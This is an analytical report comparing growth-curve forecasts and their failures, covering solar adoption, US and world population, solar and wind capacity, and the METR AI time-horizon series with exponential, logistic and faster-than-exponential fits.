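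A prior can be more than an opinion if it has a forecasting record. The standard prior has produced usable forecasts for many unrelated technologies. This record is not fully independent, since Wagenvoort and colleagues also used the 120 series to choose β and to check the prior's settings. It also has the same survivorship bias as those series.

They also tested priors tailored to a technology's stage of growth, which made forecasts from 5% of the ceiling considerably more accurate. They argue that an analyst can judge the stage from the shape of the curve, but that is doubtful for very early data, because curves at 1% and 5% of their ceilings look much alike. Their backtest used the correct stage, whereas a forecaster who has to guess it is again putting an opinion about the ceiling into the prior.

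### Models of why people adopt

Unlike a growth curve fitted to past sales, a model of individual decisions can account for a subsidy ending next year, if it includes the price that buyers will face. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Residential Solar Power Systems*, Souyris, Duan and colleagues (2026) built such a model for rooftop solar panels in Austin, Texas. They used tree cover, sunlight, and the size and value of each house to identify 42,384 households that might install panels. By 2013, 6.4% of these households had done so.

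In each quarter, a household that has no panels compares the value of buying now with the value of waiting. The value of buying is

U = ρ + α·NPV + γh + ξ + ε.

Here ρ is a baseline common to all households, NPV is the value of future savings on electricity bills minus the cost after rebates and tax credits, and h is the number of installations within a mile. The term ξ is the household's lasting attitude to solar power, and ε is a random influence in that quarter. The weights α and γ differ between groups of households. The value of waiting depends on expected future prices and on how many neighbours are likely to install panels. If it stays the same, ten nearby installations raise a suburban household's odds of buying in a given quarter by about 64%.

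Souyris and colleagues fitted the model to 33 quarters of data and forecast the next five. The table compares its average error with those of simpler models.

| Model | Average error, adopters per quarter |
|---|---|
| Full household model | 32 |
| Statistical model of households and their neighbours | 41 |
| Households expect price changes but no new neighbouring installations | 48 |
| Households ignore the future | 78 |
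| Bass model fitted to total adoption | 106 |

The Bass model's error is more than three times that of the full model. This comparison overstates the full model's advantage, because Souyris and colleagues tried 30 versions of the household model and chose the one with the smallest error in the same five quarters. Selection can't explain the whole gap, since even the worst of the 12 versions in their main comparison had an error of 86, still below the Bass model's. Versions that included neighbours had errors of 32 to 49, compared with 68 to 86 for those without, so most of the improvement over the Bass model came from knowing where the earlier adopters lived.

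This is one test in one city, over little more than a year. The model needs detailed property records and a forecast of future prices, which few people studying a new technology will have. It also takes its ceiling of 42,384 households from the initial screening rather than estimating it from the sales data, so if cheaper panels make solar worthwhile on shadier roofs, the model will miss those buyers.

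## Published forecasts that failed and forecasts that held

Forecasters who publish a forecast have to choose the curve and the data before they know the outcome, whereas a backtest reconstructs what a method would have forecast, usually with some hindsight. A published forecast can fail because the curve was wrong from the start, the process behind the growth changed afterwards, or the data were bad.

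### The population of the United States

Between 1800 and 1860, the US population grew by 33% to 36% in every decade. *Populatory Calculations*, a short note from August 1859, projected 110 million inhabitants in 1900 if the growth rate of the previous fifteen years continued. The 1900 census counted 76 million, so the projection was 45% too high. A logistic curve would not have helped much, because the counts available in 1859 showed no lasting slowdown from which to estimate a ceiling.

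An exponential curve through the first two US censuses, of 1790 and 1800, predicts the population accurately for the next sixty years. It gives 32.3 million for 1860, 3% above the count, but by 1900 it is 42% too high. Davis, in *Implications of Prospective United States Population Growth in the 1960s*, calculates that the growth rate of 1790–1860 would have produced more than 600 million Americans by 1960, when the actual number was 179 million.

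In 1920 Raymond Pearl and Lowell Reed published a logistic forecast of the US population. *Using Original Sources to Teach the Logistic Equation* (Shulman, 1997) reprints their reasoning. They assumed that growth was proportional both to the existing population and to the country's unused capacity to support people. They argued that a thinly settled country attracts immigrants and encourages large families, and that both effects weaken as it fills up. They fitted three constants to the 13 censuses from 1790 to 1910. The resulting curve had a ceiling of 197 million and an inflection point in about 1914, just after the data ended.

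Pearl, Reed and Kish (1940), in *The Logistic Curve and the Census Count of 1940*, checked this forecast against three new censuses and fitted a second curve to data that included them. The later counts in the next table come from Texas A&M University's *U.S. Population Data*.

| Census | Count, millions | 1920 curve | Error | 1940 curve | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1920 | 105.7 | 107.4 | +2% | | |
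| 1930 | 122.8 | 122.4 | 0% | | |
| 1940 | 131.7 | 136.3 | +4% | | |
| 1950 | 151.3 | 148.7 | −2% | 143.8 | −5% |
| 1960 | 179.3 | 159.2 | −11% | 153.0 | −15% |
| 1970 | 203.2 | 167.9 | −17% | 160.4 | −21% |
| 2000 | 281.4 | 184.7 | −34% | 174.3 | −38% |

The 1920 curve, which had only three constants, stayed within 4% of the census for forty years, much closer than the exponential of 1859 did over a similar period. But by 1970 the population had passed the ceiling the curve predicted.

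The three extra censuses made the forecast worse. Population growth fell from 16% in the 1920s to 7% in the 1930s. In the new fit, this slump looked like the approach to a ceiling, so the estimated ceiling fell to 184 million. Growth then recovered to 15% in the 1940s and 18% in the 1950s. Davis attributes the upswing to more and earlier marriages and a rise in births. Demographers with much more detailed information also missed it. In August 1950 the Census Bureau published three projections of births for the coming decade, and the actual number was 5% above the highest.

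*Can Knowledge Improve Forecasts?* (Keyfitz, 1982) explains why the upswing in fertility surprised forecasters. In many of today's rich countries, fertility had fallen without interruption from about 1870 to 1935, so forecasters thought it safe to assume the decline would continue. The upswing lasted two decades before fertility began to fall again.

Pearl and Reed said their forecast would hold only if there was no "serious or cataclysmic alteration" of the conditions of growth, including economic and social conditions. The baby boom arguably qualifies. But a condition this broad can excuse almost any error, because something economic or social always changes within forty years. They could have made it more useful by naming the changes that would invalidate the curve, such as a sustained rise in the birth rate.

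### Pearl's ceilings for the world

Pearl also applied the logistic to the whole world. According to Nautilus' *Will the Earth Ever Fill Up?*, his first estimate of the limit was 2 billion people, which the world had passed by 1930. Time's *Science* describes a later version, from when the population was about 2.1 billion. It starts from a nearly static 450 million in the seventeenth century and levels off at 2.6 billion about 160 years after the forecast. *Rapid Growth of the World Population and Its Socioeconomic Results* gives the population as 2.5 billion in 1950 and 7.8 billion in 2020, which is three times the second limit.

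Weak data may have contributed to this failure. The American curve was based on census counts, but Pearl's world curve covers three centuries, and much of the world had no census for most of that time. The early part of the world curve therefore depends on rough estimates. Better estimates might have given a different ceiling, but they could not have shown how fast the population would grow after 1950.

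### Solar and wind power

At the end of 2015, the world had 229 gigawatts (GW) of solar capacity and 433 GW of wind. Hansen, Narbel and Aksnes (2017), in *Limits to growth in the renewable energy sector*, fitted exponential and logistic curves to yearly figures going back to the 1990s. They preferred the logistic because it fitted more closely and because percentage growth had fallen, significantly for wind and markedly for solar after 2010. The logistic gave a ceiling of 314–397 GW for solar and 640–832 GW for wind (95% ranges). A logistic fitted to the two combined levelled off at about 1,600 GW around 2030.

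Hansen and colleagues also tried a more optimistic version that treated industry forecasts up to 2020 as observations. This roughly doubled the solar ceiling, to 665–851 GW. Adding the upper limits for solar and wind gave at most 1,800 GW.

By the end of 2025, combined solar and wind capacity was about twice the optimistic limit. The International Renewable Energy Agency's *Renewable energy highlights* (2026) lists 2,397 GW of solar and 1,291 GW of wind. The European Commission's *Snapshot of photovoltaics* (2026), which counts solar capacity on a different basis, puts solar alone at more than 2,950 GW. By its figures, the world installed almost 700 GW of solar in 2025, which exceeds the original ceiling for total capacity.

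Rypdal (2018), in *Empirical growth models for the renewable energy sector*, had already criticised the method, using data on electricity consumption instead of capacity. One objection was that the last few observations dominate an ordinary least-squares fit, as they did in the simulations. Fitting the logarithms instead gives early and late years similar weight. When Rypdal did this for solar, the fit kept improving as the ceiling rose:

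| Assumed solar ceiling, terawatt-hours a year | Squared error |
|---|---|
| 550 | 0.1608 |
| 1,000 | 0.1411 |
| 10,000 | 0.1230 |
| 100,000 | 0.1214 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1212 |

In these real data, very different ceilings fit almost equally well. Raising the ceiling from 10,000 to 1,000,000 reduces the squared error by only 1.5%, and the best fit has no ceiling.

Rypdal also rejected the significance test behind the claim that growth in wind power was slowing. The test treats each year as independent evidence, but the wind series tended to stay above or below its trend for about four years at a time. Nearly two decades of data therefore contained only about five independent observations, too few to establish a trend. The real wind series also looked like a possible outcome of simulated exponential growth with random fluctuations.

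However, Rypdal doubted that exponential growth would last and proposed a third curve, the power law:

Q(t) = p(t + t₀)^q, with percentage growth q/(t + t₀).

Here p sets the scale, t₀ shifts the starting date, and q is an exponent, unrelated to the Bass model's imitation rate. Percentage growth falls over time, but the curve has no ceiling. Rypdal fitted the curve to ten yearly observations for wind and nine for solar, leaving out earlier solar data that did not follow it. The estimated exponents were about 2.0 for wind and 2.7 for solar.

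The next table compares the three curves with capacity in 2025. The logistic and exponential forecasts use the midpoints of the parameter ranges that Hansen and colleagues reported. The power-law forecasts combine Rypdal's exponents with capacity data from Hansen and colleagues, so they only approximate Rypdal's projections.

| Capacity in 2025, GW | Logistic | Power law | Exponential | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
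| Solar | 350 | 1,300 | 6,200 | 2,400–2,950 |
| Wind | 700 | 1,200 | 2,900 | 1,291 |

For wind, the power law comes within about 7% of the actual level, although it is based on only ten observations. For solar, it gives about half the actual level. The exponential gives more than twice the actual level for both technologies. For solar, that is still much closer than the logistic, which is too low by a factor of about seven or eight.

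Hansen and colleagues were right that growth would slow. Solar capacity grew by 46% a year between 2005 and 2015, but by only 26–29% a year in the next decade, depending on which count is used for 2025. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) noted that the International Energy Agency and others generally expected a slowdown too, because of problems such as intermittency and storage. The paper's own forecast of solar prices assumed that cumulative production would keep growing at a continuous rate of 32% a year. That rate would have taken capacity from its 2015 level to about 5,600 GW in 2025, roughly twice the actual figure. The logistic failed because it predicted that growth would soon stop, when it only slowed moderately.

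*Rethinking S-curves for policy-driven energy technologies* (Jakhmola, Jewell and colleagues, 2026) offers a possible explanation. In national data, wind and solar grow erratically at first, then take off and accelerate briefly, but they stop accelerating when they supply only about 3% of electricity. A logistic curve stops accelerating at half its ceiling, so a forecaster who fitted one to such a country's data would put the ceiling at about 6% of electricity, however much further wind and solar could grow.

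### Solar ceilings from different segments of the data

Wagenvoort cites Baumgartner and colleagues on the need for better robustness analysis of S-curve forecasts. One simple check is to see whether the ceiling survives a change in the years used for the fit. Three evenly spaced observations are enough to calculate a logistic exactly, so the world solar series that Hansen and colleagues used provides many estimates:

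| Years used | Ceiling, GW |
|---|---|
| 2011, 2013, 2015 | 414 |
| 2009, 2012, 2015 | 310 |
| 2007, 2011, 2015 | 311 |
| 2005, 2010, 2015 | 631 |
| 2003, 2009, 2015 | None |

All five calculations use the same final observation. In the last calculation, percentage growth is higher in the second half of the period than in the first, so no logistic with a finite ceiling passes through the points. Changing the end date also changes the result. With the same three-year gaps, ending in 2014 gives a ceiling of 264 GW, and ending in 2012 gives no ceiling.

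Three-point fits exaggerate the instability, because a fit to all the years averages out some of the noise. But the spread from 264 GW to infinity is a better guide to the real uncertainty than the published range of 314–397 GW, which does not reflect the choice of years. *What do adoption patterns of solar panels observed so far tell about* (2019) found a similar problem in national data. In many countries, growth had not slowed enough, or the series was too short, to estimate the ceiling reliably.

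### A plateau that ended

European solar power seemed much safer to forecast. Capacity rose from 31 GW in 2010 to 97 GW in 2015, but yearly additions fell from 22 GW in 2011 to less than 9 GW in 2015. Hansen and colleagues estimated a ceiling of 95–104 GW, so the data appeared to cover the whole curve, including the plateau.

According to *German PV market continues to grow* (2025), by the German solar industry association BSW-Solar, yearly installations in Germany rose from 1.5 GW in 2016 to about 17.7 GW in 2024. Germany added about 62 GW in those nine years. Unless owners dismantled many older panels, this alone would have raised European capacity to nearly 160 GW, more than 50% above the upper end of the range.

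The coral and algae series discussed earlier gave precise ceilings once growth had levelled off. A reef has a fixed area and a laboratory flask has a fixed supply of nutrients, whereas the market for solar panels depends on prices, subsidies and electricity demand. A plateau in deployment therefore shows where growth stopped under the conditions of the time, which can change.

To support their method, Hansen and colleagues reported that logistic fits to nuclear and hydroelectric data from before 1985 would have predicted the later ceilings to within 20%, but they did not show the fits. Their appendix lists only three figures for world nuclear capacity before 1985: 16 GW in 1970, 72 GW in 1975 and 133 GW in 1980. The logistic curve through these points has a ceiling of about 150 GW, but actual capacity levelled off at around 370 GW. Hansen and colleagues may have used other data that are not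 in the appendix. Even so, an accurate nuclear forecast would be weak support for the solar one, because nuclear capacity had already reached two-thirds of its plateau by 1985, while solar capacity in 2015 was less than a tenth of its level ten years later.

Given the stall described earlier, a forecaster in 1980 could have predicted too much nuclear power by extending the rapid growth of the 1970s, or too little by accepting the logistic curve's low ceiling.

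### Telling the causes apart

| Forecast | Direction of error | Main cause | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| US population, 1859 | Too high | Wrong curve | Percentage growth declined over the next seventy years |
| US population, 1920 | Too low | Change in the process | Marriages and births rose after 1940 |
| World population, Pearl | Too low | Change in the process, perhaps also bad data | Growth accelerated after 1950, and early figures were estimates |
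| World solar, logistic | Too low | Wrong curve | A fit to logarithms found no ceiling in similar data |
| European solar, logistic | Too low | Change in the process | German installations rose twelvefold after the data ended |
| World solar and wind, exponential | Too high | Wrong curve | Percentage growth fell while capacity kept rising |

Some of these labels are debatable. If a ceiling moves, one analyst may say that the process changed and another that a curve with a fixed ceiling was wrong from the start. A practical test is whether the forecaster could have discovered the problem at the time. Trying another curve or fitting method would have exposed the weakness of the world solar forecast in 2017, but no analysis of the censuses up to 1910 could have revealed the baby boom.

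In a 1925 address that Shulman quotes, the statistician Udny Yule said that a series cannot be following a single logistic if its percentage growth rises steadily, and not just because of a temporary disturbance. He suggested that such a rise might mean a country is moving from one growth cycle to another, for example as an agricultural economy industrialises. American population growth failed this test after 1940. A forecaster who applied it in 1960 would have had good reason to abandon the old ceiling, forty years before the error reached 34%.

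Bad data are hard to identify as the main cause of a failed forecast, but the solar figures show how they can mislead. BSW-Solar had to include an estimate of late registrations in its total for 2024. Without it, the 2024 figure would have been too low, and growth could have appeared to slow. The ceiling for world solar calculated from 2011, 2013 and 2015 was 414 GW, but it would have been 558 GW if the figure for the latest year, 2015, had been 5% higher.

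Changes of definition can have the same effect. IRENA's solar total for 2025 is about 19% below the European Commission's, so extending a series from one source with a figure from the other would create a false jump or slump. Corrections can also change very old figures. The US population count for 1870 is 38.6 million in the table by Pearl and colleagues but 39.8 million in the later Texas A&M series.

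### The limits of case histories

All the ceilings in these cases were too low, which fits the downward bias that several simulation studies found. But this agreement is weak evidence, because the forecasts come from only two groups of researchers, one around Pearl and one around Hansen. If each group had been equally likely to err in either direction, both would have been too low one time in four by chance.

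Ceilings that are too low are also easier to prove wrong. The 1920 ceiling failed once the American population passed 197 million. A ceiling of 500 million could have been just as wrong, but its supporters could still say that growth needed more time. Collections of famous errors will therefore contain too many low ceilings, even if forecasters set ceilings too high just as often.

The causes differ as well. The simulated bias comes from random errors around a fixed ceiling, and in Wagenvoort's main tests it disappeared by halfway to the ceiling. Pearl and Reed believed that the population had almost reached that point, at 47% of their estimated ceiling, and their forecast failed mainly because people began to have more children. The world solar forecast is closer to the simulated situation, but its error is larger than is typical in the simulations. The forecast ceiling was at most a sixth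 of the level that solar has already reached, whereas the median simulated estimates were 40% to 70% of the true ceiling.

The direction of the error also depends on the curve. The exponential forecasts of population, solar and wind were all too high, whereas logistic forecasts tended to be too low. Reviewing only one kind would give a misleading impression of whether people usually expect too much growth or too little.

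One successful forecast is weak evidence for its method unless the method's other forecasts are also on record. Davis mentions two forecasts of the American labour force, both of 72.5 million people. In 1949 the economist Sumner Slichter gave this number for 1980, and in 1952 the chief economist of the National Planning Association gave it for 1960. The labour force reached it in 1960. The second forecast was accurate, but when many people forecast the same quantity, some will be right by luck.

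Keyfitz compared 1,000 population forecasts with the later outcomes and found "ample room for improvement". A collection this large can show how often forecasts fail and in which direction, if it includes forgotten forecasts. For technologies, that would mean collecting every growth forecast published in a given period before checking any outcomes.

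## AI capability: curves fitted to the METR time-horizon data

METR, a research nonprofit, estimates a time horizon for each leading AI system and plots it against the system's release date. The series has fewer than twenty record-setting systems, but researchers have fitted exponential, logistic and faster-than-exponential curves to it. Their long-run forecasts range from a plateau at a few hours to an infinite horizon within years.

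### From test results to a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, assembled 170 tasks, most of them in software. The shortest take a person a few seconds, such as picking out the shell script from four file names. One of the longer ones, speeding up a program that tests trading strategies, takes eight hours. The method has four steps:

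1. Skilled professionals attempt the tasks. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of their successful attempts. (For 21 tasks, the researchers estimated the length themselves.)
2. Each AI attempts each task about eight times, and every attempt counts as a success or a failure.
3. A logistic curve relates the AI's chance of success to the length of the task. The time horizon is the length at which this curve crosses 50%.
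4. A straight line relates the logarithm of the horizon to the release date. Its slope gives the doubling time.

The curve in step 3 is

chance of success = 1/(1 + (x/h)^s),

where x is the length of the task, h is the time horizon and s sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons at 80% success were four to six times shorter than at 50%. If the ratio is five, s is about 0.86, and an AI with a horizon of one hour solves about 36% of two-hour tasks and 12% of ten-hour tasks.

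This logistic is a function of task length, not time, so it doesn't imply that progress will level off. Only step 4 models growth over time, and its straight line on a log scale means exponential growth.

Thomas Kwa of METR (2026) points out that AIs are usually much faster than people at the tasks they solve, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the AI works for two hours.

### The trend in March 2025

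The first version of the paper reported that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) gives the exact figures as 212 days at 50% success and 213 days at 80%. A later revision of the first paper puts the 50% figure at 207 days, with a 95% range of 166 to 240. In that revision, the horizon rises from 2 seconds for OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) to 110 minutes for its o3 (April 2025).

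The straight line has an R² of 0.98, which is more informative here than in the five-observation examples because the series covers more than eleven doublings. But the typical model is still roughly 40% above or below the line, and that much scatter could hide a change of slope in the last year or two.

Kwa and colleagues compared the exponential with a straight line in ordinary units and with a hyperbola, which becomes infinite at a finite date. The line and the hyperbola both fitted poorly. They didn't fit curves with more parameters because they had only 12 frontier models (those at or near the best performance of their time). They also wrote that a plateau is "essentially impossible" to predict without signs of levelling off.

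A logistic doesn't fit the data poorly, but the data don't determine its ceiling. METR later put this less carefully in the Q&A of *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, calling a logistic "a poor fit" because growth has not slowed. It acknowledges in the next sentence that the ceiling is undetermined.

Kwa and colleagues extended the line to forecast when an AI would reach a horizon of one working month (167 hours). Their central estimate was mid-2029, with an 80% range about two years wide. The range accounts for noise in the tasks, runs and models, but not for future changes in the trend or the difference between test tasks and real work, which they considered the larger sources of uncertainty.

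The forecast depends much more on the growth rate than on the current level. A horizon of 39 minutes that doubles every 218 days reaches one month after eight doublings, or 4.8 years. It would take 0.6 years longer if the true current horizon were half as long, and 4.8 years longer if the doubling time were twice as long.

There was already some evidence that growth had sped up. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (METR, 2025) reports that fitting only the 2024 and 2025 models moves the projected date when AI could complete month-long tasks about 2.5 years earlier. The revised paper lists seven frontier models from that period, but one of them, o3, came out after the first version. The original evidence of acceleration therefore came from about six models, and Kwa and colleagues had low confidence in it.

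Developers had also begun training models to carry out long sequences of actions, rewarding them when the final result was right. This could keep growth above the old trend, or it could be a one-time gain, after which growth would slow again.

### The revision of January 2026

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* increases the number of tasks from 170 to 228, and the number estimated to take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. METR re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models on the new suite and kept the old estimates for the three oldest models.

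| Period of the fit | Doubling time, old suite | Doubling time, new suite | Growth per year, new suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 195.8 days | 196.5 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 165.3 days | 130.8 days | 6.9-fold |
| Since 2024 | 108.9 days | 88.6 days | 17-fold |

Over the whole period, the revision changed almost nothing. Since 2023, however, the doubling time is a fifth shorter on the new suite, largely because the estimates for older models fell and those for newer models rose:

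| Model | Old suite, minutes | New suite, minutes | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4, November 2023 | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

(The GPT models and o3 are OpenAI's, and the Claude models are Anthropic's.)

METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. The 95% ranges for the doubling time since 2023 overlap, at 129 to 211 days on the old task suite and 107 to 161 days on the new one. The two fits also use somewhat different sets of models.

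Another correction followed in March 2026. Alexander Barry of METR (2026) explains that a mistake in regularisation, a penalty that discourages extreme parameter values, had inflated the time horizons of recent models. Fixing it lowered some of those horizons by up to 20% and affected older models less. At a doubling time of 131 days, a 20% reduction equals about six weeks of progress.

### A logistic with its inflection point in June 2025

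*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, February 2026) is the most direct challenge to the exponential. It fits a logistic curve, which it calls a sigmoid, to METR's old-suite time horizons for 15 frontier models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025). The curve's inflection point falls on 6 June 2025. If this curve is right, absolute growth in the time horizon peaked on that date.

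They present the result as a rebuttal of METR's statement that a logistic fit would put the inflection point far in the future. (The revised METR paper gives no such date and says only that nobody can predict the plateau.)

Ge and colleagues also propose a reason for a slowdown. They divide an AI's ability into two parts: the base model, and "reasoning", the trained habit of working through a problem in steps before answering. OpenAI's o1-preview introduced this kind of training to the series in September 2024. The two parts multiply:

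horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning).

The base and reasoning parts each follow a logistic curve over time, and the reasoning part is zero for models without reasoning training. The constants γ₁ and γ₂ set how much each part contributes. In the fitted model, the base part has its inflection point on 21 November 2024 and the reasoning part on 6 June 2026. The total stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then levels off.

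In this model, a series can look exponential while every technology behind it is approaching a limit, because a newer component takes over as each one slows. Ge and colleagues prove a simplified version of this for any number of logistic curves with evenly spaced inflection points. Growth continues until the last inflection point, but its percentage rate drops each time a component levels off. With two identical components, for example, the growth rate halves after the first inflection point and falls to zero after the second.

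The theorem fits the METR data less well than the general idea does. The percentage growth rate of a product of logistics can only fall, but METR's doubling times have shortened. The fitted model avoids this problem because the 1 in the bracket keeps the bracket near 1 while reasoning is weak, so growth can speed up when reasoning begins to matter.

Ge and colleagues write that their goal "is not to establish a rigorous forecast of our own" but to show how fragile the exponential forecasts are. They consider continued exponential growth plausible and say that predicting whether another breakthrough as large as reasoning will come depends on knowledge of the field, not on the data. But they make a stronger claim in their conclusion, where they describe the increase as "not exponential" but plateauing or possibly linear.

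### Errors in minutes and errors in logarithms

The inflection date depends heavily on how Ge and colleagues measured fitting errors. METR's line minimises squared errors in the logarithm of the horizon, but the logistic curve minimises squared errors in the horizon itself. In the logistic fit, a 20% error on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's horizon of 173 minutes therefore counts about a thousand times as much as a 20% error on GPT-4's 5.4 minutes, and 27 million times as much as one on GPT-2's 2 seconds.

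The newest models therefore determine the fit. A logistic with the June 2025 inflection point and a ceiling of 200 minutes can pass through Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 56 minutes. That curve gives the first GPT-4 about 6 seconds instead of 5.4 minutes, which is too low by a factor of about 50. Measured in minutes, this miss adds no more to the squared error than a 3% miss on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

Rypdal made the same objection to the solar forecasts, and the same remedy applies here. METR's margins of error are roughly proportional to the horizon (historically a factor of about two in each direction), which is a good reason to fit the logarithm of the horizon. A logistic curve can only bend downwards on a logarithmic axis, but the METR series bends slightly upwards, so a logistic fitted to the logarithms would probably have had a very high ceiling or none.

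A forecaster might still want to give recent models more weight, because the causes of progress may have changed. But minimizing squared error in minutes is a poor way to do so, because it weights models by the length of their horizons rather than by a judgement about which models are relevant.

Ge and colleagues also compare the curves by their average squared error, in the same units:

| Curve | What the fit optimised | Mean squared error |
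|---|---|---|
| Single logistic | Squared error of the horizon | 27 |
| Two-part model, logistic parts | Probability of the test results | 204 |
| METR's exponential | Squared error of the logarithm | 340 |
| Two-part model, flexible parts | Probability of the test results | 512 |
| Two-part model, exponential parts | Probability of the test results | 2,875 |

The single logistic is the only curve whose fit optimised the quantity in the last column, so it had an advantage from the start. The last row shows how large such effects can be. If γ₂ is close to zero, the two-part model with exponential parts reduces to an ordinary exponential like METR's. A fit aimed at this score could therefore have matched METR's 340, yet the reported error is eight times as large. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair for this reason and that all the errors come from the data used for fitting.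 (Epoch AI, a research group, has since compared eight curves on later data instead.)

### The implied ceiling and later models

Ge and colleagues give the date of the inflection point, 6 June 2025, but not the ceiling, which is twice the fitted value at that point. On the old suite, o3 had a horizon of 94 minutes seven weeks before that date, and xAI's Grok 4 had one of 109 minutes five weeks after it. The fitted value at the inflection point must have been about 100 minutes, so the ceiling is about 200 minutes, or 3.3 hours.

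METR published its estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 on 19 December 2025, seven weeks before the paper appeared, but the model is not among the 15. Its estimated horizon on the old suite was 289 minutes, more than 40% above the implied ceiling. The 95% range was 110 to 1,268 minutes, so this result alone could not rule the ceiling out.

METR measured later models only on the new suite, so the ceiling has to be converted to that suite. The newest models that METR measured on both suites had horizons 11% to 55% longer on the new one, which puts the converted ceiling at 3.7 to 5.2 hours.

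| Model | Suite | Horizon, hours | 95% range, hours | Implied ceiling, hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Old | 4.8 | 1.8–21 | 3.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | New | 5.3 | 2.8–12 | 3.7–5.2 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | New | at least 16 | 8.5–55 | 3.7–5.2 |

In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The bottom of its time-horizon range is well above the highest version of the logistic's ceiling. The March correction doesn't explain the gap, because METR had already made it by then, and applying it to the earlier models would only lower the ceiling. This result refutes the single logistic with an inflection point in June 2025.

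The exponential in METR's original paper did no better for May 2026. Counting back from 167 hours in mid-2029 at one doubling every 207 days gives about 3.6 hours, close to the logistic's ceiling. Both forecasts were too low by a factor of more than four. An exponential that uses the January revision's doubling time since 2023 comes much closer. It reaches about 15 hours in May 2026 when started from GPT-5's 214 minutes in August 2025, and starting from o3 gives nearly the same result. So for a forecast made in early 2025, choosing the right growth rate mattered more than choosing between an exponential and a logistic.

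The two-part model is harder to refute. Its reasoning part was predicted to reach half its ceiling in June 2026, after which the total could grow to only a little more than double. METR's line was at four or five hours by then, which implies a ceiling of around 10 hours on the old suite and perhaps 11 to 16 on the new one. The range for Mythos Preview is compatible with these ceilings. But *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports from METR's November 2026 update that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks of about a working week, and that the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months or so. A working week of 40 hours is well above the estimated ceiling, if the hours on the latest suite are comparable.

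Someone who believes in the two-part model could reply that a third breakthrough has arrived. Successive logistics can fit any amount of continued growth if a new one is added for each breakthrough, but then they can't be used to predict when growth will stop. A logistic with a much higher ceiling also remains possible. The data up to late 2026 rule out a plateau at a time horizon of a few hours, but they contain almost no information about a plateau at a year.

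### Faster-than-exponential curves

Other forecasters think the time horizon will grow faster than exponentially. The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027*, uses models in which each doubling of the horizon can take less time than the one before.

One argument for faster-than-exponential growth is based on the definition of the time horizon. If an AI could do everything that human experts can do, with at least a 50% success rate, no task would be too long for it and its horizon would be infinite. Exponential growth never reaches infinity, so if anyone ever builds such an AI, the curve must at some point rise faster than an exponential. Kwa and colleagues also make this argument. Another argument is that a two-year project may require few skills that a one-year project doesn't, while a two-hour task may differ more from a one-hour task. A third is that AI systems may speed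 up the research that improves them.

These arguments don't establish when the acceleration begins or how strong it is. Suppose the horizon is 16 hours and the next doubling takes four months. If each doubling takes r times as long as the one before, with r below 1, then n doublings take 4(1 − rⁿ)/(1 − r) months, and the horizon becomes infinite after 4/(1 − r) months.

| Each doubling is shorter by | Months to 167 hours | Months to 2,000 hours | Months to an infinite horizon |
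|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (exponential) | 13.5 | 28 | Never |
| 5% | 12.7 | 24 | 80 |
| 10% | 12.0 | 21 | 40 |
| 20% | 10.6 | 16 | 20 |

The forecasts of when the time horizon will reach one working month differ by only three months, much less than the measurement error. The forecasts of when it will become infinite range from less than two years away to never. This is the ridge problem again, with the date when the horizon becomes infinite in place of the ceiling.

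The observed acceleration could reflect either a steadily shrinking doubling time or a one-time change. The time horizon doubled about 13 times between GPT-2 and Claude Opus 4.5. If each doubling took 5% less time than the last, the doubling time would halve over the series, which is roughly what METR's estimates suggest. But a single drop in the doubling time in 2024, when developers introduced reasoning training, would look much the same. If the doubling time keeps shrinking by 5% with each doubling, the horizon becomes infinite within a decade. If it dropped only once, the horizon keeps growing exponentially, or its growth slows after the new method has delivered its gains.

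METR's Kwa accepts the argument from infinite horizons but criticises the precision of the resulting forecasts. In the AI Futures Project's model, one parameter sets how much harder or easier each doubling is than the one before. Kwa says there is little data on this parameter, yet changing it can move the first "Automated Coder" from 2028 to 2050. In February 2026 Kwa reduced the model to eight parameters, listed in METR's *Notes*, and got a forecast of 99% automation of AI research in about 2032. Eight parameters are still a lot for such a short series, so most of them have to be set using other evidence or judgement.

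Estimating when the horizon becomes infinite from the success curves has the same weakness. In the formula above, the horizon depends on s, the steepness with which success falls as tasks get longer. If s shrinks towards zero while the AI still succeeds at most short tasks, the horizon grows without limit and can become infinite at a finite date. In the discussion of *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, a defender of this argument concedes that the trend in steepness is noisy. Across companies, the trend became statistically significant only when the latest observation, Claude Opus 4.5, was added, which makes it a weak basis for extrapolating to infinity.

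One such curve, the faster-than-exponential line from *AI 2027*, had a poor early record. In August 2025, *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reported that GPT-5 had an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. A reply pointed out that the *AI 2027* line reached four hours at the end of that year, nearly ten times as high. That counts against this particular line, but a curve of the same kind that reaches infinity later could have passed through the GPT-5 result.

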